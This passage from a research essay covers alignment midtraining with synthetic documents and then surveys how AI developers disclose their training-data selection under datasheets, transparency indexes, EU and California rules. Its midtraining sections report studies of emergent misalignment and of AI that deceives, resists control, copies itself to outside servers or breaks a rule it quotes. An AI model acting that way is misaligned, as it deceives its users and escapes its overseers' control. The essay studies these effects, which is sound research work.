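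These results come from a company testing its own methods on its own models, and it gives limited detail about the training mix. The researchers don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating. They report that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, but the tasks they chose for that stage reward harmless behaviour.

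### Compassion for animals

Most of this work concerns AI that deceives people or resists control. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) applied the same technique to concern for animal welfare, a value that developers have mostly ignored. They generated a few thousand documents linking AI assistants with this concern and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The model scored 77% on their own 26-question test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message.

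The comparison isn't quite fair, as they acknowledge, because the first model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Its advantage also faded during ordinary assistant training that included nothing about animals. The scores were 48% and 42% after 2,500 examples, and essentially equal, at 52.2% and 51.7%, after 5,000. A commercial model gets far more of this training, although its developer would probably also use far more documents.

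More encouragingly, the model trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for people than a model trained on documents about urban density, a topic chosen for being politically similar. The animal documents never mentioned people, and the difference remained even after some further training. This suggests that the model learned something broader than a set of phrases about livestock.

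Which model wrote the documents made a surprising difference. With identical instructions, documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, against 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini wrote better documents. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also marked the test, and they hadn't checked its marks against human judgements, so it may just have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own writing.

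### How easily the effect disappears

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter, which shares work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions money, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then showed it 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples couldn't teach it which of the two mattered.

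On new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. It had learned to do so from the documents, since the examples didn't show which to follow. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the same model followed the charter 13% of the time.

In conversation, the two versions of the model were almost indistinguishable. Both could describe the charter, and both expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit. A developer who checked the effect of the documents by asking the model about its values would have found nothing wrong.

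Even after training on the documents, the models often broke rules that the examples never showed. The charter had seven clauses, and the examples covered only five. For the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. This is a problem for the approach because developers hope documents will cover situations that nobody thought to demonstrate.

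When the researchers replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning, the documents had even less effect. One model quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew. This may not contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's tasks rewarded the same conduct that its documents described, while the dispatching tasks rewarded either motive. Baines and colleagues also cite Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who found in March 2026 that such effects tended to disappear during the training that teaches a model to reason step by step. The dispatching setup is simple and artificial, and the researchers ran most versions of the experiment only once. But commercial post-training data surely contains some examples that conflict with a developer's stated values, and few developers could promise to keep them below 2%.

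Fine-tuning is further training on a small, narrow dataset. If that dataset contains bad advice on one subject, such as medicine, the model can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and all four became broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model with aligned examples generated an answer in which it would impose "absolute censorship" as ruler of the world. O'Brien later confirmed that the method does not protect against emergent misalignment.

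Several of the same researchers then tried to build in that protection. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), they invented a new word for a "quarantine" mode and wrote documents in which AIs misbehave only in that mode. In one, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that the answer plays down a possible heart attack and that the AI would normally tell the user to call emergency services. When the team later fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, they told it that it was in quarantine mode.

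Adding these documents is similar to what archivists do when they annotate an offensive record instead of removing it, and it partly worked. Outside quarantine mode, a 120-billion-parameter model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. Misbehaviour on other subjects fell from 41% to 17%. But the method didn't work reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and prompts that merely resembled the quarantine instructions brought back some of the bad behaviour. Simply instructing the model to give harmful advice during the fine-tuning worked as well or better. Baines and colleagues mention another reason to be cautious about notes and warnings. Models sometimes fail to learn negations, so a document that says a claim is false may still teach the claim.

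Adding text can change a model's behavior, sometimes greatly, but the change is most reliable when later training encourages the same behavior. Baines and colleagues conclude that such documents can improve a sound post-training process but can't make up for serious gaps in it.

### Records without a witness

Synthetic documents fill a gap, like the interviews that some archivists commissioned. The web has plenty of text about AI going wrong and very little about AI behaving well under pressure. But the developer chooses which gap to fill, defines good conduct, and has a model write the documents that show it. At Anthropic, a second copy of Claude then reviews each document and rewrites it to fit the constitution better.

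Jenkinson trusted records that people made without a later reader in mind. Synthetic documents are the opposite, because developers commission them entirely for a later reader while making them look like products of ordinary life. One sample published by Tice and colleagues is a news report from San Francisco, dated July 2025, that describes an experiment at "NovaAI Safety Lab" and quotes experts, though neither the laboratory nor the experiment appears to exist.

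An archivist would label a commissioned record with its date and the interviewer's name. Kutasov and colleagues instruct Claude to leave out dates and authors' names, because these add no realism and might introduce contradictions. This is sensible, because an invented author is a falsehood that the model might learn, but it leaves a large body of text with no stated provenance.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a template to credit findings about compassionate AI to an institution drawn at random from a list of 50. They report that such appeals to authority were especially effective. Archivists would consider a document forged if it credited an institution with a finding it never made. A training corpus should probably meet the same standard, particularly when one aim of the training is an honest model.

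Developers may not need to disguise synthetic documents. The stories in *Teaching Claude Why* were plainly fiction, and they worked. None of these teams compared documents labelled as synthetic with the same documents unlabelled, although that would be a fairly cheap experiment. Developers could also keep the labels in a separate file, so that people could identify the synthetic documents without the model seeing the labels.

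Nobody can have read all 15 million documents, but the samples suggest that people should read more of them. One "aligned" example is a lecture about an AI that turns down computing power from a foreign government. The lecture praises the AI's concern for human welfare and its wish to keep its autonomy. It also mentions, as background, that the AI has already copied itself to outside servers, which is the *misaligned* answer in one of the test questions.

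The documents about Claude are selective in a different way. Anthropic's instructions ask for a range of opinions, including some criticism of the constitution, but don't allow any document to show Claude acting against it. Real Claude models have acted against it in the tests that prompted the work. The rule is sensible for training, because a model might copy the bad example. But anyone who later found these documents outside the training set and took them as a record of how Claude behaves could be badly misled.

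### Whose idea of good conduct

Every experiment here measures whether a model moved towards the values in the added text, but not whether those were the right values or whose they were. Tice and colleagues call the choice of values an important open problem and leave it outside their work.

The researchers based the article questions on a small group of sources: blogs by Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research, essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, two podcasts, and a scenario called *AI 2027*. Claude decided which answer to each question was aligned. Most of these decisions are uncontroversial. Few people, for example, want an AI to hide a security flaw from its operators. GPT-5.2, a model from a rival company, agreed with Claude's labels more than 99% of the time.

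In one of the exceptions, an AI has instructions that it must keep confidential, and a user asks whether anything undisclosed is influencing its answers. Claude labelled telling the user about the instructions as aligned and keeping them secret as misaligned, while GPT-5.2 chose to keep them secret. A business that pays for a chatbot would probably prefer GPT-5.2's answer, and many of its customers would probably prefer Claude's. In another case, Claude labelled it aligned for an AI to pass on safety information through a channel it had no permission to use, although elsewhere in the test the aligned answer is to stay within one's authority. Each article question had about 2,800 documents explaining the answer that Claude chose, so a disputed label could enter the training data thousands of times.

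One of the animal test's thirteen criteria is whether an answer mentions large-scale harm to animals when the user hadn't raised the subject. An animal charity worker might see that as moral seriousness, while a pig farmer asking about feed prices might call it preaching. A rise from 40% to 77% means that the model's answers better match the values of the people who wrote the test.

The method works for other values too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different statements of values, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. In the dispatching experiment, documents favouring profit worked about as well as documents favouring the charter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that developers should disclose such interventions and involve a range of interested parties in choosing the values.

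None of these teams tried that second suggestion. Researchers could try it by adapting the dispatching experiment to a real occupation. Nurses, patients and hospital managers would each write an account of how an assistant should respond to a medication error. Researchers would train a separate model on documents based on each account, and all three groups would judge all three models without knowing which was which. The results would show how much the choice of author matters to each group.

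## Surveys: what developers disclose about their selection

Researchers who run experiments like these usually publish how they chose or wrote the training texts, because others need the details to check the results. Companies that sell models publish far less. Nurses who disagreed with a company about how its assistant handles medication errors, for example, would first need to know what training text the company had added or removed, and why.

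### What the standard forms cover

The datasheet is the best-known form for describing a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues, whose *Datasheets for Datasets* was published in its final form in 2021, took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a specification sheet with each component.

The makers of a dataset first state why they made it, who they are and who paid for it. They then describe what it contains, including any offensive or confidential material, and whether it is a sample of something larger. If the sample isn't representative, they explain why. Under collection, they describe how and when they gathered the data, who did the work and for what pay, whether the people concerned consented, and whether an ethics board reviewed the project. Under preprocessing, they describe any cleaning, including the removal of items, and state whether they saved the raw data. Finally,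 they cover suitable uses, distribution and maintenance.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed the data statement in 2018 to document text and speech datasets. In its first field, the "curation rationale", a dataset's makers list what they included and what they wanted to achieve, both in the original collection and in any later selection from it. The other fields describe the language variety, the speakers, the people who labelled the data, the setting in which people spoke or wrote, the genre and topic, and the quality of any recordings.

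Google researchers published a longer template, Data Cards, in 2022. It has separate spaces for inclusion and exclusion criteria. For each change to the data, dataset makers can also note the risks and any human checks or approvals.

| | Datasheet | Data statement | Google's Data Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for exclusion | Partly: a description of what the makers removed, and an explanation if a sample isn't representative | Partly: the goals of the selection | Partly: the exclusion criteria |
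| Rejected alternatives | No field | No field | No field |
| Named decision-makers | The team and its organisation | No field | The dataset's owners and authors |
| Later review | Corrections, updates and a contact | No field | Versions and a maintenance plan |

The curation rationale comes closest to an archivist's appraisal report, but dataset makers can complete it by describing what they wanted without mentioning what they left out. The maintenance fields cover new versions of a dataset but not whether anyone will reconsider an exclusion. The datasheet's question about raw data is useful because nobody can check a filter's decisions later without the unfiltered text.

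These gaps make sense because the forms are mainly for people choosing a dataset. Someone choosing one for a medical chatbot needs to know what is in it and where it might fail. A dockworker whose page about a 1972 strike was filtered out is not one of these readers, and a complete datasheet could cover the page's removal with one sentence about removing offensive pages.

### How people fill them in

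Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, also hosts other people's datasets and supplies a template for describing them. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 of these descriptions. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had something in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Makers wrote most about what a dataset contained and how they had structured it, and least about its social effects, biases and limitations. Having something in every section is only weak evidence that the makers explained their choices.

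A University of Toronto project, *Evaluating Machine Learning data practices through a Data Curation lens*, judged the content more closely. As part of that work, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj et al., 2024) used a rubric based on data curation principles to assess 60 datasets presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, between 2021 and 2023. The documentation was weakest on environmental impact, ethics and how the makers would manage the data afterwards. Commercial pretraining corpora are unlikely to be better documented, because the makers of these datasets had submitted them for peer review as contributions in their own right.

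### Fifty-five technical reports

Before testing filters on web text, Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and their datasets. They took most of the models from public leaderboards and searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias". They sorted what they found into eight strategies.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Use only sources that researchers already trust | BERT, trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus with no further filter |
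| Start from documents that people have picked out | OpenWebText, built from pages with at least three Reddit upvotes |
| Keep text that resembles a trusted sample | GPT-3 |
| Remove text that a toxicity classifier flags | Dolma |
| Remove text by word list or other rules | C4 |
| Block whole websites | Falcon |
| Involve people in the selection | ROOTS, whose makers held events where language communities listed sites to include |
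| Apply the company's own safety policy | Gemini |

An outsider who has the list, the classifier or the trusted sample can test what most of these strategies remove. The last strategy can't be tested this way. Google's report on Gemini states that the company removed harmful content "based on our policies", so readers would need the policies to know what counted as harmful.

The reports on ten more models, including Claude, GPT-4 and Grok-2, didn't mention any such filtering. But two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, were made by training existing models further, so their developers had no pretraining corpus to filter.

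Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a rise and fall in openness. The makers of early models such as BERT didn't discuss harmful text. After critics, including Bender, drew attention to the problem in 2021, developers started to describe and publish their filters, though the survey's example, C4, came out before that criticism. More recent reports still follow the standard forms but give only generic descriptions. In its report on Gemma, a family of open-weight models, Google wrote that it filtered pretraining data "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances", using rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

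That sentence gives a purpose and two kinds of tool, and it would probably answer the datasheet's question about cleaning. But it would be equally true of a filter that removed every page about gay people and one that removed none. The survey's most recent reports date from 2024, so newer statements are needed to show whether the trend continued.

### Scores for training data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Twelve of the questions cover how a company acquired its training data, and five cover the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages.

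| Company | Acquiring data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Three further questions are about selection, with one point each for disclosing the methods a company uses to process data, the main purpose of each method, and how the company carries it out. IBM got all three points. Anthropic got none, because it scored at most three points for everything that goes into building a model, and those were all for its answers on acquiring data.

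The index's question about purpose comes closest to covering a company's reasons for its selection. A company could probably earn that point by saying that its toxicity filter removes toxic text. No question covers the alternatives the company rejected or who made the decision.

Wan and colleagues report that the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and conclude that transparency got worse. The two scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues had deliberately made some of the others stricter. Two other facts are better evidence of a decline. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, and only seven companies agreed to prepare reports for the index, half as many as the year before.

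Developers can release a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without disclosing its training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released weights but averaged only 30 points overall on the index. Some of the models it scored, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, came out in the first half of 2025, before European rules required companies to publish anything about training data.

### The European template

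Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the rule took effect.

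The template mainly covers sources. A company names its large public datasets and its crawlers, and lists the 10% of scraped domains that supplied the most text. It states whether it used licensed data, user data or synthetic data. It doesn't have to give the proportions of the mix, and it reports the total amount of text only as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one corpus in that range could be 10,000 times the size of another.

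The European Commission deliberately left data selection out of its template. According to its notice, the template protects commercially sensitive information, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Companies must describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, but the template explicitly excludes "data selection practices", such as those meant to make a model more capable. The main exception is when a company used only part of a large public dataset, in which case it must indicate broadly how it chose that part.

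This fits badly with some of the Commission's stated aims. According to the notice, summaries could help businesses assess the diversity of the data and help researchers evaluate a model's limitations. But most large developers use Common Crawl, and the audits of filters showed that the text that remains depends heavily on how developers filter it. A business that learns only that a model's developer used Common Crawl knows little about whose writing the model was trained on.

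The rules on synthetic data matter most for alignment. A company names the models that generated the data but doesn't have to disclose what the data is for or what instructions the models were given. It could therefore train on millions of documents about an AI that behaves well and report only a ticked box and the name of a model.

European law requires companies to document more than this. Under another part of the Act, they must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, covering how they obtained, selected and filtered training data and the reasons for their key design choices. The Office can request it, but the public can't. Most makers of free and open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risks. The national archives that Marshall compared also made the outcomes of their appraisal decisions easier to get than the reasons for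 them.

### Eighty summaries

In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that there were still no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. Enforcement seems to have helped. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none that the lab could find.

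*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes how the lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, got an A and an A+. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. These grades are the lab's judgements and have no legal force. They measure how well a company completed the template, so a top grade doesn't mean the company explained its selection.

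IBM and Writer, two of the top three companies in the transparency index, are both on the list of missing summaries. They may have published summaries somewhere obscure, since the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it found some companies' summaries almost by accident. It also reported that no company had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires this, and that most of those using Common Crawl didn't identify the snapshots.

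### What three companies wrote

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" but doesn't define quality or safety. Where the template calls for a list of domains, OpenAI gives categories such as research repositories and government resources. It is more specific about copyright, and says it uses a public US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude. The summary also mentions synthetic data for areas where suitable text is scarce and gives safety as one use, but it doesn't describe what the safety examples teach.

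Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes removing text only in a sentence about illegal content, which lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". It doesn't mention quality filtering. Anthropic says it deliberately included languages with fewer speakers, such as Basque and Breton, but doesn't say how much of each. It also says that some of the synthetic data came from its own unreleased models.

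Anthropic has disclosed much more about synthetic documents in its research than in the legal summary. Someone trying to find out whether Claude had learned from stories about well-behaved AI would learn more from Kutasov and colleagues' paper, though the paper doesn't list which commercial models trained on which documents.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, says filtering "may" involve removing irrelevant or harmful material, including pornographic and violent content and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* from November 2025 was slightly firmer, saying the process "involves" such filtering case by case. Neither document explains whether "violent" covers a witness's account of a massacre as well as a film of one. Google DeepMind's model card for the later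 *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

According to AIAL's *Gemma 4* assessment, Google's summary for the model is almost the same as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. It lost marks mainly for giving general answers where the template requires detail. The trend Stranisci and Hardmeier noticed in the first Gemma report has evidently not reversed.

### What an open release adds

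The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its Olmo models and the code that processed it, so outsiders can run its filters. *Dolma* (Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the corpus behind the first Olmo models, also explains some of the researchers' choices.

The team tried two settings for a filter that removed hateful text. The stricter one removed about 35% of the text and the looser one about 7%. Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally scored better, but the team chose the looser setting because it thought the strict one might remove too much harmless text and that other filters could provide a similar improvement. Stranisci and Hardmeier also credit the team with testing its toxicity classifier on different dialects of English, which few developers have done.

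A reader can disagree with that decision because the paper gives the rejected option, its measured advantage and the reason for rejecting it, all in a few sentences. However, this explanation covers only how strictly to apply the filter. The classifier learned what counts as hateful from an existing set of labelled comments, and the paper doesn't justify that standard in the same way.

A developer can publish everything and still not explain its choices. Anyone can find a threshold of 0.4 in Olmo's code, but they can't tell from the number why somebody chose it.

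### California

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics, according to a court decision quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Most of the topics are about sources, dates, copyright and personal information.

Two of the law's disclosure topics come closer to requiring reasons than anything in the European template. Developers must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. They must also disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. Explaining why they needed synthetic data is optional. The law doesn't require them to give criteria or amounts, so a developer could probably comply by writing that it filtered data to improve quality and safety.

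xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's training data transparency law. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI appealed, and the advocacy group CAIDP wrote on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a decision later in 2026.

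Part of the appeal concerns free speech. California's attorney general argues that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it makes companies disclose facts that help customers choose between products (summarized in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). That argument works well for a list of sources, but it would be harder to make for a law that required companies to explain why they consider some texts offensive, since the explanation would partly be an opinion. Lawfare warns that the outcome may affect other AI transparency laws, and that the wording of such laws matters more than many legislators assume.

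### Trade secrets

xAI told the court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that companies spend a lot of time and money finding good data, and that disclosure would give rivals a "roadmap", in a phrase from Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. CAIDP replies that xAI is claiming as its own secret a mass of material that it got from other people.

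The reply works for individual texts but doesn't address the selection. Anyone can crawl the public web, so much of the value is in knowing which parts of it make a better model. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for some selection criteria than for the sources. A rival that learned the exact settings of a filter that improved mathematics scores could copy them the same week.

A rival would gain much less from learning what a company counts as offensive, or whether it removes criticism of its own products. Outsiders also have the most reason to question these choices. A company could publish its definition, the share of text it removed and its reason, while keeping the classifier secret. The Commission's template protects a rule about political insults as fully as one about mathematics.

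IBM shows that a company can disclose nearly everything in the index and stay in business. But IBM sells to companies that want assurance about where data came from, and its scored model was small, with an estimated total cost of $10 million by IBM's own account, so its example is weak evidence of how much disclosure would harm OpenAI. One company declined to take part in the index because it thought such transparency unsuitable for firms that sell to other businesses, though the three highest scorers all do so.

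### Lawsuits

Wan and colleagues think copyright cases discourage companies from disclosing their data, and they mention that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A company that publishes a list of the books it trained on may be giving evidence to people who could sue it. Companies understandably want to avoid this, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept their silence, because the European summaries are meant partly to help people enforce their rights.

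The risk of copyright lawsuits gives developers little reason to hide most of their selection criteria. A copyright owner gains almost nothing from learning that a developer drops pages with fewer than 50 words, or how it defines harassment. Criteria can still be damaging if they reveal what a company knew, for example if a filter gave extra weight to text from a site known for pirated books. When a criterion helps a company's legal position, the company may publish it willingly, as OpenAI did with the list of piracy markets.

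### Misuse and gaming

Disclosure could also help people do harm. If a developer removed text on making biological weapons and published the full blocklist, the list might help people find that text. Tice and colleagues would also filter out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Publishing those passages to document the removal would put them back on the web, where the next crawl could collect them. These are reasons to withhold the texts and the exact terms, but a developer could still disclose that it removed laboratory protocols for certain pathogens, and say who drew up the categories and how much text they covered.

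Companies have also disclosed information at a safe level of detail about model security, where secrecy matters more. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both describe in general terms how they protect their models from theft.

People could also use published criteria to get text into a corpus. If spammers know that a filter favours pages that read like textbooks, they can write spam that reads like a textbook. This worry is reasonable for exact scores and word lists, particularly because developers reuse filters. It is weaker for criteria published after training, since nobody can alter the pages in a finished crawl. Hugging Face published its educational classifier along with FineWeb-Edu, so anyone who wanted to game that filter has been able to test text against it for years.

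### Giving critics something to quote

Companies may also describe their selection vaguely to avoid criticism, though they seldom mention this motive. A company that writes "filtered for quality and safety" gives critics almost nothing specific to attack, whereas the US National Archives' phrase "little or no research value" gave opponents of the immigration detention schedule a specific claim to dispute.

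This motive applies more to criteria than to sources, and most of all to choices about values. A developer that explained how it treats political insults, sex work or animal welfare would probably offend somebody, whatever it said. It would also draw criticism that its less open rivals avoid, so a company has little reason to go first. A rule that applied to all developers would remove that disadvantage, but the European template exempts these choices and the California law lets companies describe them in a phrase.

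## What an accountable record of data selection would contain

Even if a law required every developer to explain its choices, somebody would have to work out what a good explanation contains. Archives and open AI projects already use most of the necessary parts. Combining them in a selection record is a proposal rather than established practice, and nobody seems to have tried some of them on training data.

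Each record would cover one decision, such as whether to apply a filter, include a source or add a batch of synthetic documents. American agencies similarly list each kind of file separately in a schedule, so that people can object to one item without disputing the rest. A single account of a whole corpus would probably be as vague as the summaries companies publish now.

### Purpose and reasons

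The record would open with the purpose of the decision and the people it should serve. Archives put this in a mission statement. Jo and Gebru add that a public statement lets outsiders offer material that fits it, as they could for a collection of images of women in various occupations. Among AI projects, ROOTS started from explicit values. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model meant to serve speakers of languages that other developers neglect, so about 40% of its pretraining text is in languages other than English.

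The record would also give the selection criteria and the reasons for them, as an archivist's appraisal report does. Desai and colleagues credit the makers of The Pile with giving reasons for some exclusions, and note that this is unusual. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) gives more detailed reasons for excluding Wikipedia, which many developers treat as a standard of good writing, from a corpus intended to avoid copyright and contract disputes. Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, how a developer could comply with its licence. The foundation replied that a general notice to customers wouldn't be enough, because everyone who received the content would need one. Crediting the particular articles behind each of a model's answers would be difficult and perhaps impossible. Bommarito and colleagues accept that the foundation's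 reading may not be legally definitive, but they thought the risk to later users was too great.

Someone who disagrees knows which step to dispute. A developer could explain a definition of offensive text in the same way, although there would be no licence to cite.

Reasons are easier to judge when the developer also describes the option it rejected. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) had robots.txt files for only some of the sites in a large dataset of web pages with images, so they had to decide how to treat the rest. Keeping only the sites in their database would have discarded about 96% of the dataset. They instead removed only the sites known to refuse AI crawlers, which discarded about 2%. A reader who doesn't accept silence as consent can see how much of the dataset depends on that assumption.

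### Tests and counts

The record would give each test's threshold and known errors, and describe the test precisely enough for someone to repeat it. The archivists who reappraised the FBI's files published their definitions and sampling method for the same reason. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages, released them, and removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores. That is enough detail to reveal a possible problem, because the filter removes 5% of the documents in a language however many of them are toxic. If only 1% of the Dutch documents were toxic, at least four fifths of the Dutch documents it removed would be harmless. They don't report how many harmless documents the filter removed.

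The record should state how much text remains after every step, including any unexplained losses. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset of scanned books from Harvard Library, documents such a loss in a way an archivist would consider proper. Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes, but the team could retrieve only 1,004,977. They write that they don't fully know why the other 70,922 are missing, but suspect that some of them were never scanned and plan to investigate again.

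Developers also need to count what they repeat and add. Xu and colleagues list each source's share of the training text at each stage. They learned the value of a complete list from their first attempt at training the smaller model, when the text was stored in various people's personal folders and no single list covered it all. The software that started the run left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code, and gave no warning. The missing text and a poorly chosen learning rate made the model worse at handling text, and the team had to start again.

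### Effects by group

The next part of the record covers silences, the absences that concern archivists, using methods from audits of web filters. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) describes a simple audit in which researchers removed from FineWeb-Edu the sites that refused AI crawlers, then sorted the documents by topic and format to see whether the mix had changed. For Dolma, the Allen Institute went further and tested a toxicity classifier on different dialects.

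People are harder to categorize than topics. Jo and Gebru point out that the US census offered three racial categories in 1860 and eight in 1890. The record should therefore list the categories, who chose them, and the accuracy of any software that assigned them. For some groups, the accurate entry may be that nobody could measure the effect.

### Synthetic documents

For synthetic documents, the record would serve the same purpose as an archive's label on a commissioned interview. It would list the models that wrote the documents, the instructions they were given, anything those instructions ruled out, the number of documents, and their share of the training text. Cargnelutti and colleagues do something similar on a small scale by marking every software-generated field in their dataset.

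Tice and colleagues publish the instructions they gave models for writing documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, which is more than most developers do. But the main text lists six models as the writers, while the caption beside the instructions lists only two, and one of those two, GPT-5 Nano, isn't among the six. Readers can't be sure which models wrote the documents.

### Who decided, and who disagreed

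Committees at the Hoover archives make the broad decisions, and professional staff make the detailed ones. A selection record could likewise give the role of whoever approved each criterion. Xu and colleagues keep a public spreadsheet of their datasets, which they call the "authoritative record of the final decisions", and describe who contributed to the project, but these don't show who made which decision.

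The proposal to record dissent has little precedent. The US National Archives answers outside comments in writing, but Marshall's guidelines for archives have no provision for recording the views of staff who disagreed. Engineers might also keep quiet if they expected their objections to be published. The public version of the record could include the objection without the objector's name.

### Comment, review and withdrawal

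Notice and comment come from American federal procedure, and none of these AI projects has an equivalent for its selection criteria. Harvard's dataset comes closest. The team released the catalogue information to everyone and the text under a noncommercial licence to people who share their contact details. They held back the scans, although researchers and libraries can ask to see them. They also invited advice on how to publish the rest. This advice concerned access rather than selection, but the team asked for it while they could still change their plans.

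Comments on training data would also have to come early. Xu and colleagues freeze the list of datasets before each stage of training, because changing it partway through could make the software repeat or skip documents without anyone noticing. Some weeks before that freeze, a developer could publish its proposed criteria, without having to publish billions of pages, and then answer the main objections in the record.

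The record could also set a fixed date for review, and the natural time is before the next model's data freeze. There are archival precedents for this: archivists reappraise old files, and Hackman wanted documentation plans to include target dates.

Withdrawal has better precedents in AI. Dolma's developers accept requests to remove personal information and plan to update the dataset in response. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues took the million English and million non-English sites that supplied the most text, collected the robots.txt files they could reach in January 2025, and applied the refusals to crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. They treated sites with no available file as usable. For the next version, Xu and colleagues extended the rule to images and listed the datasets where they couldn't apply it because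 the original page addresses were missing.

These refusals express owners' wishes only crudely. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) notes that a robots.txt file can either allow or refuse access, so an owner can't use it to admit only noncommercial open-source models. It mentions registries of people's preferences as an alternative. A refusal may also not be the owner's choice, since Lawenda traced most refusals on Czech sites to software suppliers' defaults.

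Withdrawal also doesn't remove what models have already learned from the text. Apertus 1.5 continues the training of Apertus 1.0, so it may retain what the earlier model learned from a site that refused after January 2025. The record should list the models trained before a withdrawal took effect.

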